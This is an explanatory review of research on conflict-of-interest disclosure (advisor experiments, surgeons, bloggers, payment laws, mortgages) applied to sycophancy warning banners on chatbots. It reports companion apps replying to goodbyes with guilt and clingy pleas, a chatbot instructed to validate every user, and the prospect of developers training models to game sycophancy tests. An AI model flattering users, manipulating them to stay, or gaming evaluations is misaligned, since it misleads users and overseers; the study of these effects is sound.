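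Common knowledge means that both people know about the conflict and each knows that the other knows. Choosers were least likely to follow the advice when they read in the note that the advisor didn't know about the disclosure. They could then reject the advice without seeming to refuse a favour or question the advisor's motives.

In the last of these experiments, some choosers decided in front of the advisor and could change their choice after the advisor left. With disclosure, 43 percent of those who had followed the advice to take the worse lottery switched. Without disclosure, fewer had followed that advice, and none switched. Other choosers decided only after the advisor left. Among them, disclosure still raised the share taking the worse lottery from 12 to 42 percent, even though fewer advisors recommended it with disclosure (58 percent) than without (79 percent). Their decision was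 not entirely private, because the advisor would later learn of it from whether a $5 voucher arrived by email.

None of the four changes made people better off with disclosure than without it. The experiments with the note had no group without disclosure, but the original experiment, which had slightly different prizes, did. In that group, 42 percent took the worse lottery, and the lowest rates in the table's first two blocks, 53 and 43 percent, are no better. Where choosers could change their minds, 41 percent ended up with the worse lottery after disclosure, compared with 21 percent without it. Each condition had only about 40 pairs, so the exact figures are uncertain.

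### Does a chatbot exert this kind of pressure?

Several of these changes already apply to ordinary chatbot use. In the example of the quarrel with the sister, the warning comes from the banner, not from the chatbot's replies. The user can decide away from the screen and change their mind later. The chatbot normally receives no information about whether they apologised, and it doesn't visibly benefit from the decision. Because a sycophantic chatbot usually supports what the user already wants to do, following its advice isn't much of a favour either. The panhandler effect should therefore be weak. Insinuation anxiety might still discourage a user from asking whether the chatbot is just being nice, but there seems to be no direct evidence on this.

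People apply some social rules to machines. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, describes a theory from 1994 that people do this even when they know the machine isn't human. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) points out that many users write "please" and "thank you" to chatbots, even though chatbots have no social standing that rudeness could threaten. Such habits seem to be changing as people get used to chatbots. Studies of robots and voice assistants reviewed in *Polite But Boring?* (2026) found that people were more willing to help a robot that asked politely, but had mixed results on whether people resist orders more or less when they come from more human-like machines.

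The clearest evidence of politeness under pressure comes from companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, sent simulated goodbyes to six of these apps. Five responded with guilt, curiosity hooks or similar tactics 37 percent of the time, while the sixth, a wellness app, never did. The researchers then had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. People stayed for another 16 seconds on average after a neutral farewell, and for 42 seconds when the companion replied "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!"

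Guilt did not explain why people stayed longer. The researchers found more support for anger, which led people to send more messages, and for curiosity when the companion hinted that it had more to say. Still, in the 250 continued conversations they read, they classed 43 percent of users' responses as polite. Some users reassured the companion, but 75 percent also repeated that they were leaving, so being polite did not necessarily mean giving in. These were single conversations with an unfamiliar companion, and De Freitas and colleagues note that guilt may matter more in longer relationships.

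People may also feel less judged by AI. MIT Sloan describes experiments by So, Sussman and Yang in which most people preferred a human adviser to an equally competent AI, except when they would have to reveal something embarrassing. If people worry less about what an AI thinks of them, they may also find its advice easier to refuse.

The closest test of disclosure itself is *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026). Investors in its online experiment chose between two funds, one of which was always worse given the amount they had invested. Without advice, 36 percent picked the worse fund. When a chatbot promoted it, 66 percent did. In another group, the chatbot supposedly came from the investor's bank, and investors knew that a real participant playing the bank would earn a bonus depending on their choice. In that group, 65 percent picked the worse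 fund when the chatbot promoted it. The disclosure neither protected investors nor increased compliance, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out an increase close to the one in the die-roll experiments.

This is some evidence that the burden of disclosure doesn't carry over to chatbots, but the investors didn't know which fund earned the bonus. They could only guess from the chatbot's advice, so the disclosure was a much weaker request for a favour than an advisor's handwritten statement. Greubel and colleagues also had human advisors give advice through a chat window, but the bonus was always disclosed, so we can't tell whether disclosure by a person would have added pressure in the same task. Nobody seems to have had a chatbot disclose its own bias and then measured how uncomfortable users felt turning down its advice.

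## Surgeons, bloggers and patients: disclosures that raised trust or changed nothing

A sycophancy warning describes a tendency, whereas advisors in the die-roll experiments disclosed a reward. The closest human parallel to the warning is a surgeon's disclosure to a patient that surgeons tend to favour surgery, a bias that can come from training and experience alone. The University of Utah's *when doctors admit bias patients are more likely trust them* (2016) mentions a survey that asked doctors what they would choose if they had localised prostate cancer. Surgery was the choice of 79 percent of male surgeons, while 92 percent of radiation oncologists chose radiation.

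Some surgeons tell their patients that they are biased towards surgery. *Effect of physician disclosure of specialty bias on patient trust* (Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel, 2016) examined the effects of this admission, first in recordings of real consultations and then in a randomised experiment. In both, people who heard the admission were more likely to choose surgery.

### What the recordings show

The recordings came from 219 men with localised prostate cancer at four Veterans Affairs hospitals. This cancer usually grows slowly, and surgery and radiation have similar results over five years, so patients have time to weigh their options. In 35 of the consultations, the surgeon acknowledged a bias toward operating. Of these 35 patients, 25 (71 percent) had surgery, compared with 47 (26 percent) of the other 184.

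In the raw figures, patients were 2.8 times as likely to have surgery if the surgeon had disclosed a bias. A news report, health-1newsworld's *Disclosure of Specialty Bias Shown to Impact Treatment Outcomes* (2016), gives a ratio of 2.07 (95 percent confidence interval 1.47 to 2.92). The lower ratio is presumably adjusted for differences between the patients, such as age and cancer stage.

Adjustments like these can't establish that the admission caused the difference, because the surgeons chose when to make one. The two groups of patients didn't differ significantly in how much they favoured surgery before the consultation, but with only 35 patients in one group, a real difference could easily have gone undetected. Surgeons may also have been more candid with patients who seemed well suited to an operation. The size of the gap depends on what counts as an admission. An earlier analysis identified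 admissions in 58 of 243 recordings, and 43 percent of those patients had surgery, compared with 27 percent of the rest.

Surgeons who admitted their bias also recommended surgery more strongly. In a newspaper article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Paradox of Disclosure* (2016), Sah suggests that they may have expected patients to discount their advice and wanted to make up for it, which would be strategic exaggeration. Surgeons also gave stronger recommendations when they mentioned that the patient could see a physician from another specialty, which fits this explanation. But surgeons who were already confident about operating may instead have felt more obliged to mention their bias and the alternatives. Either way, some of the patients' preference for surgery may have come from the stronger recommendation.

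### What the experiment adds

In the experiment, 447 men without prostate cancer watched video clips of an actor playing a surgeon. They imagined being the patient and heard about surgery and radiation. A randomly chosen group also saw a clip in which the surgeon stated his bias and added, "Remember, I'm a surgeon so I know more about surgery than radiation."

| Outcome | Bias admitted | No admission |
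|---|---|---|
| Chose surgery | 74% | 65% |
| Thought the surgeon was biased | 66% | 40% |
| Trust in the surgeon, out of 7 | 5.65 | 5.44 |

Here the admission caused the difference, because participants were randomly assigned to hear it and the surgeon couldn't change his advice in response. The effect was 9 percentage points, much smaller than the 46-point gap in the hospitals. If the two groups were about equal in size, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 1 to 18 points. The rise in trust was only just statistically significant, with a standardised effect of about 0.2. An earlier experiment of the same kind, with 377 men, found a larger difference, with 87 percent choosing surgery after an admission and 68 percent without one.

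More of the men recognised the bias, so many of them clearly understood the admission, but they didn't treat it as a reason to discount what the surgeon told them. It also didn't make them significantly more likely to say they would see a radiation oncologist before deciding.

In the die-roll experiments, people complied despite trusting the advisor less. According to the researchers' statistical analysis, these men complied more because they thought the surgeon was more of an expert, not because of social pressure. That is plausible because a surgeon who says "I know more about surgery than radiation" admits a bias but also reminds patients that he or she knows a lot about surgery. We can't tell from the experiment whether a plain "I'm biased toward surgery" would have had the same effect.

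Disclosure increased the surgeon's influence, which is the opposite of what it is supposed to do, but it did not necessarily leave the men who switched to surgery worse off. Surgery and radiation were both reasonable choices, and the study did not measure whether the men's choices suited them.

### A sponsored blog post

Readers can also take a disclosed payment as a sign of expertise. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018) tested this in one field study and five experiments on blogs, reported in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*. In several of the experiments, people aged 18 to 24 read a popular blogger's post about making a small apartment look bigger. The post praised an apartment-search website, and some readers saw a statement in large bold type that the website had paid for the review.

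Readers who saw the statement trusted the blogger more, particularly as an expert. They were also more inclined to share the post, visit the website and take the blogger's advice. Yet fewer than half could recall the disclosure afterwards, so the researchers think that readers mostly processed it automatically while paying attention to the rest of the post. Readers may have noticed that a company had chosen to work with this blogger but not considered how the payment might have affected the review.

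To test this explanation, the researchers asked some readers to write down their thoughts about the disclosure. This made the post less persuasive than it was with disclosure alone, and only these readers saw the blogger as more biased than readers without a disclosure did. But the post often remained at least as persuasive as it had been with no disclosure. Thinking about the payment weakened the boost from disclosure but did not reliably make readers discount the post, as disclosure is meant to make them do.

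The field study covered more than 150,000 posts from 99 leading fashion and beauty blogs. Only 346 disclosed a conflict of interest, and these drew more positive comments than the others. This is weaker evidence than the experiments provide, because companies may sponsor posts that readers would have liked anyway.

Attention may help explain why disclosure lowered trust in the die-roll experiments but raised it among blog readers. Advisees choosing between two short lists of prizes had little to look at besides the advice and the advisor's handwritten statement, while blog readers also had pictures, tips and a familiar author. But the die-roll advice was also visibly bad, while the blog's tips on decorating a small room were mostly harmless and gave readers little reason to look for signs of dishonesty.

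### Patients who got a letter

*Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (Rose, Sah and colleagues, 2021) reports a hospital trial that avoided most of the problems described so far. The trial included 1,903 Cleveland Clinic patients who had appointments with physicians earning more than $20,000 a year from industry. The researchers told a random subset of them about these payments in their appointment-reminder letters. The information came from the hospital before the physician gave any advice, and patients could think about it at home. Some letters also explained the possible risks of such payments, the possible benefits or both.

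Patients who received a disclosure did not miss or cancel more appointments than the others. After the appointment, 867 of 1,276 eligible patients completed a survey. Disclosure clearly improved their knowledge, and 57 percent were aware of their physician's conflict, but it did not significantly change their trust in the physician or the hospital. Explaining the risks and benefits made no significant difference either. Among patients who remembered the letter, only 6 percent said it had affected their opinion of their physician.

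With this many respondents, the trial would probably have detected all but a small change in trust. The result is therefore more likely due to how hard it is to doubt one's own physician than to patients missing the letter or finding it awkward to contradict a doctor. Someone who is ill may have waited weeks for the appointment, and changing doctors would mean starting again with a stranger who might also receive payments.

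The trial didn't measure how patients responded to the advice itself. Skipping an appointment is a drastic reaction to learning about a consulting fee. A patient could more easily keep the appointment and ask whether there is a cheaper drug, and Rose and colleagues' main outcomes would not have shown this.

*‘You feel like you’ve been duped’*, a British study of how health professionals declare their interests, describes a US trial in which a mailed disclosure left patients' trust in their physicians unchanged overall. Three months later, about a fifth of the patients who recalled the letter said it had increased their trust. Patients also felt more confident that they could judge how conflicts of interest might affect their care. If that confidence is misplaced, a disclosure could make people less careful.

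National disclosure did lower trust slightly. *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians* compared people in most of the United States with people in three states that already had disclosure laws. After the federal government began publishing payments, trust in the medical profession fell by 0.35 points more in the rest of the country than in those states (95 percent confidence interval 0.12 to 0.58), or about 2 percent of the earlier average of 15.3. The comparison group contained only 144 people, and the study did not randomise exposure to the disclosures.

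### Reviewers who knew what to look for

Patients may lack the knowledge to correct for a conflict of interest, but peer reviewers are experts whose task is to find weaknesses in research. Leslie John and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, published in the BMJ in 2019. Some reviewers received the authors' full conflict-of-interest statements before they began, and others did not.

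Reviewers who received conflict-of-interest statements gave manuscripts an average overall rating of 2.74 out of 5, compared with 2.70 from reviewers who did not. When the authors had a conflict to declare, the averages were 2.96 with the statement and 2.85 without it. That difference was not significant, and the ratings with the statement would have been lower, not higher, if reviewers had discounted the work because of the conflict.

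These reviewers have a reasonable defence, since they had the whole manuscript and a well-run study doesn't become worse because a company paid for it. But a conflict of interest can also influence things the manuscript doesn't reveal, such as which results the authors left out. A reviewer who wanted to correct for this would have had no obvious way to work out how many points to take off.

### Borrowers who chose the dearer loan

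People in the studies so far discounted too little or not at all, but mortgage borrowers discounted too much in an experiment reported in *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition* (Lacko and Pappalardo, 2004), a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff report. The US housing department had proposed requiring mortgage brokers to disclose what lenders paid them. A large part of this was the yield spread premium, which a lender pays for a loan with a higher interest rate than the borrower could have had. Banks and other direct lenders could also profit from a higher rate, but the proposed rule did not require them to disclose it.

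FTC staff showed just over 500 recent mortgage customers the costs of two hypothetical loans and asked which was cheaper and which they would choose. One loan represented a broker's and the other a direct lender's, though the forms didn't label them as such. Some customers saw a form that disclosed the broker's premium, and others saw the same form without that disclosure. The staff tested three versions of the disclosure, including one they worded themselves.

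When the broker's loan was the cheaper of the two, these percentages of customers chose it:

| Version of the disclosure | With disclosure | Without disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Housing department's original proposal | 65 | 94 |
| Revised form | 70 | 85 |
| Revised form with FTC wording | 60 | 85 |

After a disclosure, 16 to 27 percent of customers picked the more expensive loan, compared with at most 3 percent without one. Some others were undecided or had no preference. Confusion about the price seems to have been the main cause. About 90 percent of customers identified the cheaper loan without the disclosure, but only 63 to 72 percent did so with it. Many apparently counted the premium as an extra charge, although the broker's loan was still cheaper overall.

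The bias against brokers also appeared when the two loans cost the same. Without disclosure, 78 to 83 percent of customers said they would take either one, compared with 25 to 30 percent with disclosure. About 60 percent of customers who saw the disclosure chose a particular loan, and between three quarters and nine tenths of these chose the direct lender's.

This is a backfire in the strict sense, because the borrowers would have paid more for the same thing. But nobody took out a loan in the experiment, and Lacko and Pappalardo used simplified forms that made the disclosure easier to notice than it would be among real mortgage papers. FTC staff had warned about this kind of confusion before the experiment. Still, all three versions produced large effects. The researchers recommended giving borrowers clearer information about the total cost of each loan so they could compare loans directly.

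### What if the chatbot admits the bias itself?

In the quarrel example, a company could instruct the chatbot to admit its bias instead of showing the banner. The user would then read something like, "I do tend to agree with people, but I think you had every reason to be upset." Experiments on such admissions seem to be rare, so any prediction has to draw on the human studies.

A chatbot that disclosed a tendency to agree with people would probably get a weaker boost to its perceived expertise than the surgeon or the blogger did. The surgeon's admission was also a statement about his skills, and the blogger's suggested that a company valued the blog, but a tendency to agree isn't a sign of expertise. The chatbot could still gain trust by sounding candid, although choosers in the die-roll experiments didn't rate advisors who disclosed their conflict as any more honest.

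The word "but" may be a greater risk, because a user could take it to mean that the chatbot has already allowed for its bias and still thinks the user was right. The user would then seem to have nothing left to correct. Many of the men who watched the surgeon's video recognised his bias and chose surgery anyway. They may have reasoned similarly, though the researchers did not test this.

Such an admission also wouldn't help the user tell sound judgement from flattery if the chatbot made it in every conversation, because it would appear equally often before both. A statement about the particular answer could be more useful, for example that the chatbot has heard only one side of the quarrel.

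The admission could also change the rest of the reply. A language model generates each part of a reply from the text before it, so an opening sentence about agreeing too easily might lead to a more critical judgement or a more emphatic endorsement. This would be much easier to study than the surgeons' behaviour, because researchers can give a chatbot the same question hundreds of times, with and without the admission, and compare the advice.

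The mortgage experiment raises a different problem for both admissions and banners. If only one company discloses its chatbot's sycophancy, users may conclude that other chatbots are more objective, and could switch to one that flatters them more.

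## When disclosure made advisors behave better

Advisors in the coin-jar and die-roll experiments couldn't give up their conflict of interest, but many real advisors could. The Association for Psychological Science's *No Conflict* contrasts a doctor who takes research money from a drug company with a lawyer who recommends going to trial and will earn more from a trial whatever the merits of the case. If both have to disclose their conflicts, only the doctor can avoid the embarrassment, by turning down the money.

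### Letting advisors refuse the conflict

Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, tested this with a guessing game between advisors and advisees who never met. Advisors saw a grid of 900 dots and learned exactly how many were filled. Advisees saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 if they guessed the number of filled dots in the grid to within 10.

In the first experiment, with 97 pairs, advisors had no choice about the conflict of interest. They earned $5 if the advisee guessed too high and $10 if the guess was at least 100 too high. Disclosure backfired, much as it had with the coin jars. The average advice rose from 29 to 92 dots above the true number, and the average guess rose from 14 to 100 dots above it.

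In two further experiments, advisors chose how they were paid. They could accept the conflict and earn $10 if the guess was at least 100 too high, or refuse it and earn $5 if the guess was accurate. Some advisors knew that the advisee would learn their choice, and others knew that it would stay secret. The larger experiment added a group who could decide whether to disclose their choice. If they decided not to, the researchers told the advisee that they had declined to disclose it.

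| | Advisors who refused the conflict | Average advice, dots above true number | Guesses within 10 dots | Advisee's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **101 pairs** | | | | |
| No disclosure | 37% | 62 | 14% | $0.71 |
| Mandatory disclosure | 67% | 8 | 35% | $1.73 |
| **248 pairs** | | | | |
| No disclosure | 61% | 57 | 30% | $1.49 |
| Mandatory disclosure | 84% | 23 | 51% | $2.53 |
| Voluntary disclosure | 76% | 32 | 52% | $2.59 |

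Mandatory disclosure led significantly more advisors to refuse the conflict of interest in both experiments, and advisees earned more as a result. Voluntary disclosure worked almost as well, although the improvement in the advice fell just short of statistical significance. All 65 advisors in the voluntary group who refused the conflict said so. Of the 20 who accepted it, 11 also disclosed it, mostly because they thought the advisee had a right to know.

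In the larger experiment, the refusals explain nearly all of the improvement from mandatory disclosure. Advisors who refused the conflict of interest gave advice that was correct to within a dot on average, while those who accepted it exaggerated by about 145 dots, whether or not they had to disclose it. If disclosure had changed only how many advisors refused, the average advice would have been 23 dots too high, exactly as observed. In the smaller experiment, refusals account for a little over half of the improvement by the same calculation.

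It is less clear whether disclosure helped advisees whose advisor kept the conflict. In the smaller experiment, they earned more with mandatory disclosure ($1.47) than without it ($0.16), but in the larger one they earned less with it ($0.36) than without it ($0.52). Each group in these comparisons had only 14 to 31 pairs.

Most advisors who refused the conflict of interest gave ethical reasons. Those reasons may partly reflect how they wanted to see themselves, but in the smaller experiment, those who refused did earn less than those who accepted. In the larger experiment, accepting the conflict paid significantly better only when it was not disclosed, so some advisors may have refused because they expected advisees to ignore conflicted advice.

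Voluntary disclosure probably works less well when nobody points out that an advisor has stayed silent. Sah and Loewenstein cite research on films that studios release without first showing them to critics. These films earn more than films with bad reviews, because some moviegoers don't take the lack of reviews as a bad sign.

### Reminding advisors of their duty

Even advisors who can't avoid a conflict of interest may give better advice if disclosing it reminds them of a duty to their clients. In Sah's experiments on professional norms, disclosure tended to make advice more biased when people without professional training played financial advisors, but less biased when they played medical advisors. Among practising financial and medical advisors, disclosure typically reduced bias.

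Sah explained the difference in *When conflict of interest disclosures backfire*, a podcast from BETA, the Australian government's behavioural economics team. People who imagine being a financial advisor draw on a stereotype in which self-interest is normal. Real financial advisors think their job is to put clients first, and many of those in the experiments took offence at the idea that their advice might be biased. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Calories and conflict* (2021) reports Sah's conclusion that organisations where self-interest is the norm may need to change that norm before introducing disclosure.

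Cain and Banker dispute this explanation. Cain, who ran the coin-jar experiments, notes that advisors there could plausibly have believed their own figures. The same was true of the financial advisors in some of Sah's experiments, but the medical advisors knew that the option they were paid to recommend was clearly worse for the advisee. Recommending it would have been a plain lie, which may have restrained them more than any medical norm did.

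When Sah made the lie equally obvious in both settings, medical norms still made a difference. Cain and Banker accept this as evidence that disclosure can reduce deliberate lying. They don't accept it as evidence that disclosure reduces unintentional bias, which they consider more common among doctors. A doctor who sincerely believes a sponsor's drug is best may already feel they are putting patients first.

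However, disclosure can fail to help even when biased advice would plainly be a lie. In the first dot experiment, disclosure made the advice much worse, even though advisors knew the exact number of dots and advisees knew that they did. Those advisors had no professional duty that disclosure could remind them of, and they couldn't refuse the conflict of interest.

### Laws that publish payments to doctors

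Drug companies' payments to doctors allow a test of disclosure outside the laboratory, because doctors can refuse the payments. Massachusetts introduced a law in 2009 that made such payments public. *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure* (Chao and Larkin, 2022) compared prescriptions by 5,730 doctors in Massachusetts and four other states over four years. After the law, Massachusetts doctors prescribed significantly fewer brand-name drugs relative to doctors in the other states. The drop began before the state had released any data, so patients' reactions to the published payments can't explain it. Chao and Larkin suggest that some doctors changed their behaviour to avoid looking biased.

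UCLA Anderson Review's *Public Disclosure of Drug Company Gifts* describes what appears to be an earlier version of this study, limited to doctors at academic medical centres. In that version, the drop was about 4 percent, with no matching rise in generic prescriptions. Some patients therefore seem to have gone without a prescription, which is an improvement only if they didn't need the drug.

*Let the Sunshine In* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2020) compared doctors in counties on either side of the Massachusetts border and also found a decline in prescriptions for all three types of drug studied: statins, antidepressants and antipsychotics. Neither study can completely rule out that something else changed in Massachusetts at the same time.

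Publishing payments seems to matter more than reporting them to the authorities. *Mandatory Disclosure* (Chen, Levonyan and colleagues, 2019) used legal settlements that had revealed $316 million in payments to doctors across the United States, including in states without disclosure laws. In four places, companies had to report payments to the authorities, who kept them confidential, and payments there were no different from those in states with no disclosure law. In the three states that made payments public, doctors who received less than $100 got less than similar doctors elsewhere, but doctors who received more than $100 got more.

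Chen and colleagues explain the increase by supposing that doctors want more money in return for being named, so companies stop paying those who do little for sales and pay the others more. Sah and Loewenstein hoped that disclosure would discourage large gifts more than small ones. They call it "self-calibrating" because a free holiday is more embarrassing to disclose than a free pen. In these states, however, publication reduced small payments while large ones grew.

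Studies of the federal law, which has made payments in every state public since 2014, disagree about its effect on payments:

- Cheng, Duan and Zhou (2024), in *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act*, compared Massachusetts and Minnesota, which already had disclosure laws, with neighbouring states that did not. The number of doctors receiving meals from four large companies fell by almost 900 more in the average neighbouring state. Travel payments didn't change significantly in the main analysis.
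- Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2021), in *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians*, followed payments to 50,000 doctors from the makers of diabetes drugs. Online publication had no significant effect on average, but payments may have risen for expensive drugs and for doctors who prescribed heavily.
- *Impact of US industry payment disclosure laws on payments to surgeons* found that orthopaedic surgeons received more payments after the law, mostly food and drink, but that the median payment was smaller.

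In *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it*, Lexchin (2026) reviews more evidence that large payments continue after they are made public. Between 2014 and 2018, the share of doctors who received payments fell, but those who received more than $50,000 a year continued to get as much or more. Lexchin also mentions a possible case of disclosure making conflicts more acceptable. As an annual meeting of eye doctors tightened its disclosure rules between 2008 and 2015, the share of participants who declared a financial tie rose, although stricter rules would produce more declarations even if nobody had acquired a new tie.

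The federal law's effect on prescribing looks small when measured nationally. In 2021 the government extended the law to nurse practitioners, physician assistants and similar professionals. *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications* (Nadeem, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the generic share of these professionals' prescriptions then rose 0.23 percentage points more than the share among physicians (95 percent confidence interval 0.19 to 0.27). The researchers consider this too small to matter clinically. Generics already made up about 85 percent of these prescriptions, so there was limited room for improvement.

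### Protection for people who never read the disclosure

The Massachusetts results fit a broader pattern in which disclosure often works because the people who must disclose change their conduct, rather than because recipients make better choices. Sah and Loewenstein cite *Full Disclosure*, a 2007 book by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, for this point. For example, car manufacturers improved their designs after rollover ratings became public, and restaurants in Los Angeles became cleaner when they had to display hygiene grades.

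This kind of disclosure can protect a diner who never looks at the grade. It also avoids many of the problems in the earlier experiments, since the diner doesn't have to estimate a bias or correct for it. But a restaurant has less reason to care about a bad grade if it expects every diner to ignore it.

### Who is the advisor when a chatbot gives the advice?

When a doctor takes a company's money, the person with the conflict of interest is also the one giving the advice. With a chatbot, the model writes the advice, but the developer trains the model and earns money when users return, so a disclosure could affect the two differently.

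In the example of the quarrel with the sister, the banner alone can't make the model exaggerate more or less. The model responds to the text it receives, which doesn't include the banner unless the company adds it. Strategic exaggeration and moral licensing within the conversation would both require the model to have information about the warning.

A company could tell the model about the disclosure by adding a sentence to its instructions, such as "Users have been warned that you may agree with them too readily." This might make the model more careful, as an instruction to put accuracy first did in the *FIGS* tests. Or it might lead the model to agree more freely, perhaps because the human writing it was trained on contains many examples of people who give a warning and then feel excused.

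To find out, researchers would have to compare answers given with the sentence, without it, and with a version that mentions the bias but not the warning, because mentioning sycophancy alone could change the answers.

The developer is more like the advisors in the human studies, because it can reduce the bias and has a commercial reason not to. If every chatbot has to carry the same banner, its developer is in much the same position as the advisors who had to disclose a conflict of interest they couldn't refuse. The banner could make the problem worse if managers feel they have done their duty by warning users. It also gives them little reason to improve the model, because the same wording is true of a chatbot that agrees with mistaken users in 1 percent of conversations and of one that does so in 60 percent.

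A published sycophancy score would give developers something to improve, as hygiene grades did for restaurants. Outside researchers already publish such scores, as in *FIGS*. But a single round of results can't show whether publication changes models. Even if scores improved over several rounds, developers might have reduced sycophancy for other reasons, or trained their models to do well on that test.

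Developers who choose what to publish could also pick a test that makes their model look good, because different tests rank models differently. If developers respond as the drug companies did, they may first give up the sycophancy that benefits them least. A chatbot might stop agreeing that Nice is the capital of France but still take the user's side against the sister, which users seem to like more.

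Ratings from users would be a poor substitute for such tests. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, advisors earned 75 cents whenever an advisee selected them and another 50 cents if the advisee then chose a particular jar of coins. Advisees rated them from one to five stars, and future advisees could see the average. After disclosure, advisors valued the same jar about 52 cents higher when it earned them the bonus, but their ratings averaged 3.40 stars, almost the same as the 3.49 without disclosure. These advisees at least wanted accurate advice. Chatbot users often rate a model higher when it flatters them, so a developer competing for good ratings would have a reason to make its chatbot more sycophantic.

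## Warning banners above a sycophantic chatbot

The banner about agreeing "even when you are wrong" comes from an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues in which 2,610 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot instructed to side with every user. The design avoided several problems that undermined disclosure in the human studies. The chatbot's instructions didn't mention the banner, so the chatbot couldn't exaggerate to compensate. Participants answered in a survey and didn't have to contradict anyone. The warning also described a real bias.

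### A chatbot instructed to take the user's side

Participants came from Prolific, a website for paid studies, and most were aged 25 to 44. To qualify, they had to have experienced something "very similar" to one of four short scenarios about boundaries in a relationship, getting involved in someone else's business, excluding someone, or making someone uncomfortable. The scenarios were ambiguous enough that a sensible friend could have sided with either person.

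Each participant then sent eight messages to the chatbot, a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. Its instructions were to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", to stay polite and empathic, and not to propose any action unless the user asked about one. So someone who had quarrelled with a sister would have had to bring up apologizing themselves, and the chatbot would have answered as if they had done nothing wrong.

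The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four conditions, which differed only in the banner that stayed above the chat:

- **No banner.**
- **Basic.** "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- **Sycophancy.** A statement that the chatbot is AI, followed by "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- **Impact.** The sycophancy banner plus a sentence stating that this behaviour harms people's social relationships and well-being.

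After the chat, participants rated the chatbot on perception measures that included moral trust (roughly, whether it seemed honest and well-meaning), performance trust (whether it seemed competent and reliable), objectivity, and how likely they were to use it again for similar questions. They also completed two influence measures. For self-perceived rightness, they answered one question about whether their behaviour in the conflict was in the right or in the wrong. For repair intent, they rated three statements, such as "I should apologize for what happened."

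### Small drops in trust

The table gives standardised effects relative to no banner, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets. A negative number means people shown the banner gave lower ratings.

| Measure | Basic | Sycophancy | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust | under 0.08 either way | −0.18 (−0.29 to −0.07) | −0.16 (−0.27 to −0.05) |
| Performance trust | under 0.08 either way | −0.11 (−0.22 to 0.00) | −0.11 (−0.22 to 0.00) |
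| Objectivity | under 0.08 either way | −0.11 (−0.22 to 0.00) | −0.11 (−0.22 to 0.00) |
| Likelihood of returning | under 0.08 either way | −0.15 (−0.26 to −0.04) | −0.11 (−0.22 to 0.00) |
| Self-perceived rightness | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Repair intent | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

Ibrahim and colleagues published the intervals for the last two rows. The intervals in the first four rows are approximations calculated from the effect sizes and an average of about 650 people per group.

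The basic banner made no significant difference to any measure. Participants probably already knew they were talking to an AI, so the banner gave them little new information. The result may not apply when people could mistake a chatbot for a human.

The other two banners lowered people's opinion of the chatbot only slightly. The largest effect was a drop of 0.18 in moral trust among people who saw the sycophancy banner. With a drop that size, a randomly chosen person who saw that banner would be less trusting than a randomly chosen person who saw no banner about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the banner had no effect.

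The additional sentence about harm to relationships and well-being didn't lower trust any further. The impact banner did reduce ratings of the chatbot's response quality (d = −0.14), and the researchers report such a drop only for this banner.

Some of these results are less certain than the published p-values suggest. For the impact banner, the three effects of −0.11 have p-values between 0.010 and 0.012. In groups of about 650, an effect of that size should have a p-value just under 0.05, like the one reported for the sycophancy banner's effect on performance trust (0.049). With several measures and three banners, one or two results this close to the threshold could easily occur by chance. The drops in moral trust, and the drop in the likelihood of returning after the sycophancy banner, are better supported.

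Neither warning significantly changed how much the chatbot made people feel understood, validated and cared for. People who had read that the chatbot might validate them when they were wrong felt about as validated as everyone else. The effects were at most 0.07 in either direction, though the data are also compatible with a drop of up to about 0.18.

Part of the drop in trust may come from participants repeating what the banner had told them. Someone who has just read that a chatbot may agree with people who are wrong can easily say it seemed less objective, without having doubted anything it wrote about their own conflict.

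The researchers don't report whether participants remembered the banner. Some must have read it, or trust wouldn't have fallen. But if many overlooked it, as the blog readers often did with the sponsorship disclosure, the averages understate the warning's effect on both trust and influence among those who read it.

### Reading the null results

None of the banners significantly changed self-perceived rightness or repair intent. Ibrahim and colleagues preregistered a rule for when such a result counts as evidence that a banner has no meaningful effect. They set d = 0.15 as the smallest improvement that would matter, where improvement means a fall in self-perceived rightness or a rise in repair intent. The data support the prediction of no meaningful effect only if the whole confidence interval lies below that threshold, and contradict it if the whole interval lies on the improvement side of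 zero. Any other result is inconclusive.

| Banner and measure | Largest improvement within the interval | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, rightness | 0.15 | Too close to call |
| Basic, repair intent | 0.14 | No meaningful effect |
| Sycophancy, rightness | 0.19 | Inconclusive |
| Sycophancy, repair intent | 0.17 | Inconclusive |
| Impact, rightness | 0.20 | Inconclusive |
| Impact, repair intent | 0.09 | No meaningful effect |

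Two of the six comparisons meet the rule and three don't. The sixth, the basic banner's effect on rightness, can't be classified because the rule requires a value below 0.15 and the published figure of 0.15 is rounded. Both results for the sycophancy banner are inconclusive, although it has the simplest wording that warns about the bias.

The abstract's claim that the warning "does not reliably reduce" the chatbot's influence is therefore accurate. But the researchers also write that warning labels "do not reduce users' susceptibility", which is a stronger claim than their own rule supports.

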